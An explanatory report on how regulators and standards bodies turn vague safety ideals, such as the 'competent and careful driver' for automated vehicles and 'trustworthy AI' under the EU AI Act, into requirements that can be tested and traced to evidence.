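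The safe-distance formula needs the true speeds and distances. If the sensors measure a front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is 20 m/s, the vehicle will calculate a safe distance about 5 metres too short. It will then keep the distance it calculated and still break the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that their guarantee concerns planning, and that developers can check sensing separately on recorded data. They propose at least two independent systems for detecting every object. If each system made a dangerous mistake once in 32,000 hours, and the mistakes were independent, both would make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain or fog could affect both systems at once. According to IEEE's working group page, perception errors are outside the scope of IEEE 2846.

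*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that changing road conditions can also put vehicles in an unsafe situation, even though each was following the RSS rules. For example, two cars with a safe gap on dry tarmac might reach a patch of ice, where the same gap is much too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different braking values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the vehicle has to detect the ice before it can use the right value.

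RSS lets a vehicle assume that hidden road users behave reasonably, because a vehicle that had to allow for something approaching at any possible speed from behind every building could never join a main road. For example, it may assume that a child behind a parked car won't suddenly run into its path. Most people would consider a driver careless for assuming this outside a primary school at three in the afternoon, even if the driver had right of way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the speed assumptions vary by location, so a regulator could require more caution near schools. But the regulator would need to identify such places in advance, while a human driver might slow down on seeing a ball roll into the road.

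A vehicle that keeps very long distances can also cause trouble, because other drivers will cut into the gap or overtake impatiently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an assumption about hidden obstacles because it would require a gap of about 45 metres at 30 m/s, which they consider too defensive for a motorway. With the values from the worked example, their own formula requires 111 metres at that speed, or 66 metres if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s². They could answer that an automated car can respond faster and brake harder, but then the shorter gap is safe only if its brakes and tyres perform as expected.

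Ordinary drivers often keep less distance than formal rules require. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports road tests in which both human drivers and assistance systems changed lanes with smaller gaps than the critical distance in UN Regulation 171. A vehicle that obeyed the rule would therefore behave differently from the traffic around it. The rule isn't necessarily too strict, since common driving can be careless.

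A careful driver also allows for other people's mistakes. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes drivers' duty of care towards pedestrians as asymmetrical, meaning that the driver should be cautious and anticipate what others might do. RSS includes part of this duty. A vehicle with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has enough distance, and the fifth rule requires it to swerve or brake to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault.

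However, that duty to take evasive action begins only when the situation is already dangerous. Mattas and colleagues object that RSS, like the regulation's original models, allows only no reaction or an emergency one, while defensive drivers slow down gently beforehand. *Vision Zero* (2019) partly answers this by extending RSS to earlier, smoother braking while keeping the mathematical guarantees. That would make the ride more comfortable and prevent some emergencies, but it wouldn't cover duties unrelated to distance. A car could keep every RSS distance and still hold up an ambulance, although Regulation 157 requires vehicles to obey national traffic rules on responding to emergency vehicles.

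## Road vehicles: proving a system matches a "competent and careful" driver

Regulation 157 can use a simulated driver because it deals with a few situations on motorway-type roads. A driverless taxi in a city also meets cyclists, double-parked vans and police officers directing traffic, and nobody has a formula for how a careful driver would respond to all of them. In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved rules for automated driving systems in general. These rules also compare the system with a careful human driver, but the manufacturer has to work out what that driver would do.

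The forum approved two texts with matching technical requirements because countries regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 suits places such as the EU, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records twelve parties voting for the global regulation, including China, the EU and the United States, and three abstaining. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

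*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper the British Department for Transport published a week before the vote, quotes the draft's key clause, which requires the system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The clause begins "As a general concept", so testers should not expect a score.

### What the manufacturer has to show

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes five main parts of the draft global regulation. The last column gives examples of what an authority might check.

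| Part | What the manufacturer does | What an authority might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manages safety from development to use on the road, with independent audits | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Operational design domain | States the places, roads, weather, light and traffic the system is meant for | Whether the description is exact enough to test against |
| Testing | Combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads | Whether the simulation predicts what happens on the track |
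| Safety case | Argues from evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Whether the evidence supports each claim |
| In-service monitoring | Investigates and reports safety-relevant events, and updates its list of hazards | Whether the reports match the data stored in the vehicles |

Simulation, track tests and road tests support each other. A simulation can run 100,000 small variations of a child stepping into the road. A track test with a dummy can show whether the real car stops where the simulated one did. If the real car needs 24 metres to stop and the simulation predicted 20, the 100,000 runs are poor evidence of how the car will behave. Road tests add situations that neither the simulation team nor the track team thought of.

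Most of the table consists of process requirements. Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The drafts also contain outcome requirements, but Sidley found no objective, quantitative ones. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", so somebody has to decide what counts as causing one. The system must also give "immediate feedback" when a user tries to switch on a feature. This requirement needs only a time limit, such as half a second, for a tester to check it with a stopwatch or a log file.

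According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a British paper of 30 September 2026 compared different sections of Regulation 185. The paper found some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. An authority can still devise its own test for a requirement that lacks an assessment provision, but another authority might devise an easier one.

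### Who decides what "careful" means

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 on the key clause. Under the proposal, the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent and careful driver, taking account of national differences. It can use a reference driver, as in Regulation 157's simulation, or a set of behaviours that a competent and careful driver would show.

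A fuller version from July, also summarised by UNECE, tells authorities not to presume any one approach is better and lets manufacturers combine several. It adds that data on human drivers need "appropriate selection, processing and interpretation". A lot depends here on the word "appropriate", which is one of the adjectives INCOSE warns against.

Suppose two manufacturers build reference drivers from the same recordings of people driving at 50 km/h. One uses the median reaction time, 1.5 seconds, and the other uses the reaction time of the quickest drivers, 1 second. Both assume braking at 7 m/s².

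| | Median driver | Quick driver |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled before braking | 20.8 m | 13.9 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | 34.6 m | 27.7 m |
| A child steps out 30 m ahead | Unpreventable | Preventable |

If an authority accepts both explanations, the same crash counts against the second manufacturer and not the first. A manufacturer that relied on behaviours might avoid the calculation by requiring its car to slow to 30 km/h beside a row of parked cars when children are nearby, as a careful driver probably would. At that speed, even the median driver would stop in about 17 metres.

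Testing whether a system is careful also requires deciding whom it should be careful towards. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". According to UNECE's record, some experts questioned whether a system should have to respond to insects, for example. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the things systems must handle, and the experts agreed to return to the definition later.

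As with acceptable risk for medical devices, the company proposes the standard and an authority decides whether to accept it. But Regulation 185 belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply to whichever authority is most sympathetic to its idea of a careful driver. The guidance is meant to reduce differences between authorities. UNECE describes a May draft as explaining the requirements without adding obligations, so the guidance can't set a minimum reaction time. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for the guidance's possible adoption.

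### "Unreasonable risk" in the engineering standards

The safety case has to show that a system is free from unreasonable risk, a phrase car engineers have used for years. ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for electronic systems, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It calls a risk unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", so the technical term still depends on moral values.

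Four standards help developers work with the phrase:

| Standard | What can go wrong | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A part fails, such as the computer that controls the brakes | How severe, likely and controllable each hazard is |
| ISO 21448 | Everything works as designed but not well enough, as when low sun dazzles a camera | How much remaining risk is acceptable, and how much testing would show it |
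| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI component makes errors, perhaps because its training data lacked wheelchair users | Which measures of the component's performance to use, and the thresholds |
| UL 4600 | The argument for a driverless vehicle's safety has gaps | What the argument claims, and what performance counts as safe |

ISO 26262 is the most prescriptive of the standards. Once the developer has rated a hazard, a table assigns it one of four levels, from A to D, which determines how rigorous the work must be. For level D, the standard offers a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A buyer can hold a supplier to that figure, but it covers only hardware failures, such as failing chips, and a car with no such failures can still drive too close to a cyclist.

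ISO 21448 covers the cyclist case, but the developer has to set the acceptable rate of harm. Suppose it accepts one injury crash per million miles. To be 95% confident that the system does better, it needs about 3 million miles of representative driving without an injury crash. If it instead accepts one death per 200 million miles, it needs about 600 million miles without a death. Few developers could drive that far before launch, so they have a practical reason to choose criteria based on more common events and then argue that these predict the rarer ones.

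UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must cover, so an assessor can reject one that omits, say, maintenance. It doesn't specify how safely the vehicle must drive. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reasonably classified UL 4600 as a process measure in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), along with functional safety (the subject of ISO 26262) and safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448). The framework doesn't include ISO/PAS 8800, which didn't exist yet.

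A developer could define unreasonable risk as any risk above the careful driver's. This definition is coherent, but the developer still has to describe that driver.

### Britain's three candidates

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test" before the transport secretary authorises it, in addition to meeting the technical rules for vehicle types. To pass, it must be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. The transport secretary judges this with the help of a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the statement to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

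Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three similar-sounding standards. The same vehicle could meet one and fail another. An example is a car that never hits anything but often brakes sharply for no good reason, so other drivers run into the back of it.

| Proposed standard | Evidence needed | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | A description or model of that driver | Fail, because a careful driver wouldn't brake like that |
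| As safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault | A finding about who was to blame for each crash | Possibly pass, if the blame falls on the drivers behind |
| Safer overall than the average human driver | Crash rates for the vehicles and for people | Depends on whether the rear-end crashes outweigh the ones it avoids |

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The Commissions left the choice to the government, which proposed "competent and careful". In the consultation that followed, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others feared that vehicles couldn't meet this one or that it wouldn't reduce collisions.

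The Department for Transport kept the "careful and competent" standard in its June 2026 draft. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody could define one. When the department asked people to describe driving that was better than careful and competent, many listed the same behaviours as for careful and competent driving. It also expected that extra requirements would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. In workshops for the department, members of the public found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

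### Ten principles without numbers

The draft breaks the "competent and careful" driver standard into ten principles. Most describe behaviour, because that is how the public and most respondents described careful driving. Each principle still leaves something for the assessor to decide.

| A self-driving vehicle should | Still to settle |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | How many minor breaches are too many |
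| 2. Keep control at all times | How hard it can brake and still be driving "smoothly" |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | How early it has to respond |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | How much it should slow down in rain |
| 5. Behave predictably | Which people have to be able to predict it |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | When extra risk to one group is "disproportionate" |
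| 7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | What being "considerate" to a child or a cyclist involves |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Which signals and instructions it must recognise |
| 9. Drive itself only within its design limits | How soon it must notice that it is about to exceed them |
| 10. Suit the territory where it operates | How closely data from elsewhere must match British conditions |

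The ninth principle is the closest to a test. If a vehicle's limits exclude snow, a tester can send it into snow and see what it does. The sixth is unusual because it concerns outcomes for different groups, so testing one vehicle on a track can't do much to show whether it is met. Suppose automated cars cut deaths among people in cars by 100 a year but added 10 deaths among motorcyclists. Roads would be safer overall, as the Act requires, but the vehicles would probably breach the sixth principle.

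The transport secretary might still authorise a vehicle that clearly fails one principle but does well on the others, because the principles use "should" and the secretary is required only to have "particular regard" to them.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It objected that small British trials couldn't provide enough data, that some police forces' collision records were unreliable, and that results would arrive after the decision to authorise. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of authorisation, but they don't rule out numerical limits on behaviour, such as a minimum gap when overtaking a cyclist, which a tester can measure in an afternoon.

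Driving examiners have some experience of judging whether behaviour meets a standard. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. At a workshop, one member of the public suggested using the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and other participants liked the idea.

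The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for examiners at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. The advantage over an imaginary driver is that researchers could recruit people who meet this standard, put them in a simulator with a car cutting in, and measure when they brake. The results could also show how much careful drivers differ, which a single simulated driver can't.

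But entry to examiner training is evidence of how well people drive when someone is assessing them. It may be better evidence of competence than of care, since a skilled driver can still be careless when tired. An automated car doesn't get tired, so comparing it with people at their best is probably fair. However, it has different weaknesses. Examiners can assume that a person who stops for a red light will also understand a police officer's raised hand, but they would need to test a machine on both.

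### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven enough miles for its safety outcomes to be compared with those of human drivers. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. The department also cites a study, again using data supplied by Waymo, in which the cars had 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

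This is strong evidence about the Law Commissions' third standard, the average driver. It is less direct evidence about the first, because ordinary crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers have half as many serious-injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's cars, which have 15% as many as the average driver, would have 70% fewer than careful drivers. Waymo's cars would do worse than careful drivers only if careful drivers had more than 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than average. The insurance study is more relevant to the second standard, to the extent that insurers pay according to blame.

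Crash rates are a poor measure of some kinds of bad driving. Suppose several driverless taxis drove into a road section closed for construction, and one tried to pass police cars that were holding traffic back. If nothing collided and nobody was hurt, a regulator who tracked only crashes and injuries would miss these events.

A regulator who looked at behaviour would see mistakes for which a learner driver would probably fail a test. Under the British draft, entering the closure would breach the first principle, which covers temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and trying to get around the police cars would breach the eighth. Such driving could endanger construction workers on a closed road even if no car had hit one yet.

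Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, they will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible but needs checking, because a system could do well on every tested behaviour and still crash in a situation that no person would find difficult. The Act allows for this check by requiring an annual report on how the vehicles perform. Waymo's figures couldn't serve as the British evidence on their own, because the tenth principle calls for comparisons with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable locations.

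Researchers are looking for measures that link driving behaviour to crashes. The European Commission tested two, following distance and time to collision, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, the crash scored as riskier about 88% of the time on following distance and about 83% on time to collision. A fleet produces these readings all day, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait for injuries. But recognising a crash from the seconds around it is easier than predicting which of two fleets will have more crashes next year.

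### The argument over flexible standards

Regulators and manufacturers defend the flexible standard mainly by arguing that no fixed test could suit every vehicle. A night-time delivery van and a motorway lorry need different limits, and new technology could make today's test pointless. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations told the UN forum that the safety-case approach ensures high safety while "maintaining flexibility for innovation". Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed rules that apply to any technology and use, because they should prevent a confusing variety of national rules. The Department for Transport says common rules also reduce costs and spread safety technology faster.

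Critics doubt that authorities can enforce a standard that the manufacturer interprets. Some of the 80 respondents to Britain's 2025 call for evidence told the Department for Transport that its approach relied too much on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. They compared it unfavourably with how governments license drivers and regulate medicines. Others thought "absence of unreasonable risk" might be too vague to use and might conflict with the Act's terms, such as "acceptably safe".

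Some manufacturers also object to the vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported performance-based rules but told the US regulator that it was "concerned" about the careful-driver clause and wanted requirements "that can be assessed and verified". Without such requirements, a company may have to redesign its product after an authority disagrees about what counts as careful. American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN text into its own regulations.

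The strongest argument for flexibility is that a regulator who fixed a reaction time as early as 2026 might have chosen badly, and manufacturers would have designed for that number. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, likewise calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology. But this argument supports leaving the number open only while authorities learn what it should be. To learn that, they need to compare both the reference drivers and behaviours that manufacturers propose and the later results on the road. The UN group revising the rules has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. It could then replace the manufacturers' differing assumptions with shared minimums, at least for common situations such as a child stepping out between parked cars.

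## The European Union: from "trustworthy" to legal duties and standards

In 2018, the European Commission set up an independent group of AI experts, which published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The European Union (EU) concept of "trustworthy" AI has since been developed into a questionnaire, a law and a set of technical standards, most of which are still drafts.

Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts left "lawful" to existing law. For the rest, as Agbese, Khan and Mohanani (2023), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, explain, they derived seven requirements from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability):

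- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability.

A pilot checklist divided each requirement into narrower ones and attached questions to them. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) quotes a question about whether the developer assessed the forms of attack to which the system could be vulnerable. A developer could truthfully answer yes without fixing any of the weaknesses found.

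The experts revised the checklist in 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which organisations use to assess themselves. One of its transparency questions is whether the organisation surveys users to find out if they understand the system's decisions. The question is useful, but the list has no pass mark, so an organisation could answer yes even if its survey showed that only 30% of users understood.

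### What the AI Act kept

The AI Act of 2024 made parts of the guidelines binding, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

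| Document | Transparency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | Traceability, explainability and communication | Resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility |
| 2020 list | Questions about explaining decisions and checking that users understand | Questions about monitoring and documenting accuracy |
| AI Act | "Sufficiently transparent" to deployers | An "appropriate level", kept up throughout the system's life |
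| Standards | A draft in development | Limits that the provider (the company responsible for the system) sets for its own tests |

The guidelines also covered transparency for people affected by a decision, but Article 13 requires only that deployers be able to understand the system. It doesn't require the system to be understandable to a rejected job applicant, for example. Another article lets affected people ask the deployer to explain some high-risk decisions.

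Compliance with part of Article 13 is easy to check because the article lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Checking whether deployers can interpret the system's output requires a test. For example, a provider could show 50 recruiters 20 rankings each and require them to identify the main reason for a ranking at least 90% of the time. The Act does not require this test or the 90% threshold.

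Similarly, a provider that declares an accuracy of 71% has met its duty to declare, but somebody still has to decide whether 71% is appropriate. A single figure may also be too coarse. For pedestrian detection, Kuwajima and Ishikawa recommend splitting the test data by type of pedestrian and weather. The results could show that a system's accuracy is appropriate for adults in sunshine but not for children in rain.

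### What became voluntary

Of the requirements in the guidelines, the Act kept the least of societal and environmental well-being, which covered sustainability, social impact and democracy. The Act largely left these to voluntary codes of conduct, although providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption. It also left stakeholder participation, which the guidelines included under fairness, to these codes.

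The first standard written to support the Act covers quality management. Its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), also makes processes for reducing environmental impact optional. Providers "should" establish them, and in standards "should" marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement.

Some evidence suggests that companies neglect what the law doesn't require. Agbese and colleagues interviewed ten executives at Finnish software companies and found that they generally treated privacy as a legal requirement and gave the other ethical requirements no specific consideration. The sample was small and came through personal contacts, so it can't show how common this is.

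### How a harmonised standard works

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies from 34 countries. Their joint AI committee writes a draft and sends it out for comment, a stage known as the enquiry. After the standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If the standard does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

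The citation creates a legal presumption that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its request for the AI standards, the European Commission ties this presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which include transparency and robustness. An authority can still show that a system breaks the law, but the presumption puts the provider in a much stronger position.

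Providers don't have to use harmonised standards. The quality management draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own technical solution. The company would have to document and justify that solution, with objective evidence that it meets each legal requirement. This is more work than following a harmonised standard, and the company can't be sure that an authority will agree that the solution complies.

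### The standards in late 2026

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has finished this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The other main standards were still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

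| Subject | Stage | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In force since October 2026 | The limits for accepting test results |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 | How much risk is acceptable |
| Trustworthiness, part 1: logging (prEN 18229-1) | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 | The appropriate level of traceability |
| Trustworthiness, parts 2 and 3: transparency and human oversight | In development in July 2026 | Not yet settled |
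| Bias (prEN 18283) | In development in July 2026 | Not yet settled |

The drafts on quality management, risk management and logging set no numerical threshold for how well a system must perform, so providers have to choose their own. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and neither does ISO 14971 for medical devices. A bias standard with one limit for every use would also be hard to write, because fairness measures conflict and a suitable limit for hiring might not suit credit scoring.

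The quality management draft requires providers to write requirements that are complete, unambiguous, verifiable and consistent with each other, much as INCOSE recommends. Test plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. This is an improvement on a questionnaire, because a provider can no longer just answer "yes, we assessed robustness".

As under ISO 14971, though, two providers could choose very different limits. Suppose each sells software that ranks job applicants and tests it by reformatting 1,000 CVs without changing their content. Provider A allows at most 1% of applicants to move more than ten places in the ranking, and provider B allows 10%. If 4% move that far in both tests, A's product fails and B's passes. Employers who ask only whether the product meets the standard won't learn this, so they should ask for the limits too.

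The quality management draft also defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, and notes that the general standard ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations too. The draft's definition covers only lawfulness, the part of "trustworthy" that the experts left to others in 2019.

The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), usefully ties how long a provider must keep logs to the possible harm rather than to a fixed number. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for people to identify it and trace it to its cause. For a program that misses eye disease, this could mean several years, because a patient may not lose sight until long after the test. The Act itself sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, one of its few numbers that a tester can use directly.

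A separate standard for robustness may take longer than one for transparency. The 2025 quality management draft referred readers to part 2 of the trustworthiness standard for accuracy testing, but by July 2026 part 2 covered transparency. Luxembourg's list includes a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, but no draft with "robustness" in its title. The list names only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, though, so one of the others may cover robustness.

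### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, before most of the standards existed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
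|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers blamed the postponement on delayed standards and guidance, and on countries' slowness in setting up authorities to enforce the rules. They expected compliance to cost significantly more if the original date were kept. This is a fair concern for a small company that would have to guess what an authority considers "appropriate". However, according to the quality management draft, the Act's requirements are written so that people can assess conformity "even in the absence of harmonized standards". If that were true in practice, there would have been less reason to wait.

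The new date doesn't leave much time either. CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027, six months before the first deadline, and the Commission then has to review it. The quality management standard took legal effect about two and a half months after its publication was announced.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of its ranking software in November 2027, it can generally keep selling the same version after the deadline without meeting Articles 13 and 15. The duties apply once the provider significantly changes the design. This spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to release products early and avoid improving them. An employer buying software in 2029 should therefore check whether the duties apply to that version.

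The Omnibus also weakened a duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, which an inspector could have checked by testing what staff knew. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. This is a process requirement, so a company could meet it by running a training course even if staff learned nothing from it.

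### Medical devices and vehicles

The AI Act applies to many medical devices that use AI. The AI is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. A program that diagnoses eye disease would usually be high-risk. From August 2028, its manufacturer will have to meet the Act's requirements as well as those of device law.

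Manufacturers can combine much of the work by adding AI risks such as bias to their existing risk management and using one quality system for both laws. The Commission can also limit an AI Act requirement where device law gives equivalent protection. It has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work.

Vehicles are in a different part of the Act's list of products, so Articles 13 and 15 don't bind their manufacturers directly. Instead, the EU is supposed to write corresponding requirements into vehicle law. For now, whether a driverless car is acceptable in the EU depends mainly on vehicle approval rules, such as the UN regulations.

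The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into the same group as vehicles. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, with protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the Act.

### Who decides about fundamental rights

Standards committees have long experience with questions such as how much current a plug can safely carry, but the AI standards also cover risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that private standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, and civil society groups found it hard to influence them.

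The legal role of harmonised standards strengthens this objection. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release four of them, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The unelected committees that write them therefore do part of a legislator's job.

The standards organisations reply that they turn legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify, and that they develop standards openly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that all national members and stakeholders can comment during the enquiry. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*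 reports that European trade unions took part in a committee meeting in Copenhagen. The Commission also reviews each standard before it takes legal effect.

This shows that outside groups have access, but not how much influence they have. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards that do well in the enquiry and to deal with the comments in the next version, a measure they describe as exceptional and temporary. A civil rights group could therefore make a good objection and the standard could still be published unchanged. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around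 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The standards organisations' drafts leave each provider to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, even though the provider has a financial interest in the answer. The quality management draft only recommends that providers consider consulting people about fundamental rights. One of its examples calls it "essential" to consult workers about hiring software, but the examples are not requirements.

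A deeper disagreement is whether risk management is a suitable way to protect fundamental rights at all. The risk management draft defines risk much as ISO 14971 does, but it counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm. Suppose hiring software unlawfully rejects 10 out of 10,000 applicants because of their ethnicity. A provider used to product safety might consider a rate of 0.1% acceptable, but a court hearing one applicant's case would ask whether that rejection was lawful, however rare such rejections were.

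The drafts partly allow for this difference. The quality management draft doesn't require the severity of a risk to rights to be a number, and bases it on factors such as whether anyone can remedy the harm and whether the harm affects children. The risk management draft has an annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights, but the annex is only informative, so providers can set their criteria without following it.

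## Tracing a value through to its test evidence

Arief and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the metrics they used and keep dated, signed test reports. An authority reading these reports needs to know which duty or value each test supports, and which duties have no test.

Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement forward to its tests and back to the value it came from. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes two definitions, taken from technical standards and reports, that match these directions. The first concerns how well people can establish relationships between items such as requirements and verifications, and the second concerns how well each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing".

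Engineers often record the links in a traceability matrix. Here is one for the hospital's triage tool, with invented results. In this matrix, "equitable" means that every group of patients gets the same protection from dangerous mistakes.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E1. The tool shall underrate at most 5% of urgent cases in each language group | T1: 1,000 past urgent cases per group | Pass, 4% in the worst group |
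| E2. The tool shall underrate at most 5% of urgent cases in each age group | T2: 1,000 past urgent cases per group | Pass, 3% in the worst group |
| E3. When a record lacks a main symptom, the tool shall ask for a nurse's assessment | T3: 500 incomplete records | Pass, all 500 |
| E4. Staff shall offer each patient the intake questionnaire in a language they read | None | None |

A supplier who reported only test results could truthfully claim that every test passed. Tracing forward from "equitable" reveals that nobody has tested E4.

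Tracing backward from tests to requirements can also reveal a test with no matching requirement. Suppose the supplier tests whether the tool responds within three seconds, but no requirement in this matrix calls for that. The test may serve another value, such as safety, or somebody may have deleted a requirement and forgotten the test.

### Links that software can check

User requirements often sit in a tender document while the tests sit with the code, and people reconstruct the links by hand, if at all. Arief and colleagues built VNVSPEC, an open-source program that stores requirements, links and test results as data, so that a team can check them whenever it changes the code. It works like this:

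1. The team writes each requirement with an identifier, a reason, a verification method and acceptance criteria. The program checks the wording against eight rules.
2. The team breaks the requirement down into three tiers. Tier 1 states what the user needs, tier 2 adds a metric and a threshold, and tier 3 is the test or proof.
3. Typed links join the tiers. A `derives_from` link connects a tier 2 requirement to the need behind it, and a `verifies` link connects evidence to the requirement it checks. The program rejects circular chains, so no requirement can derive from itself.
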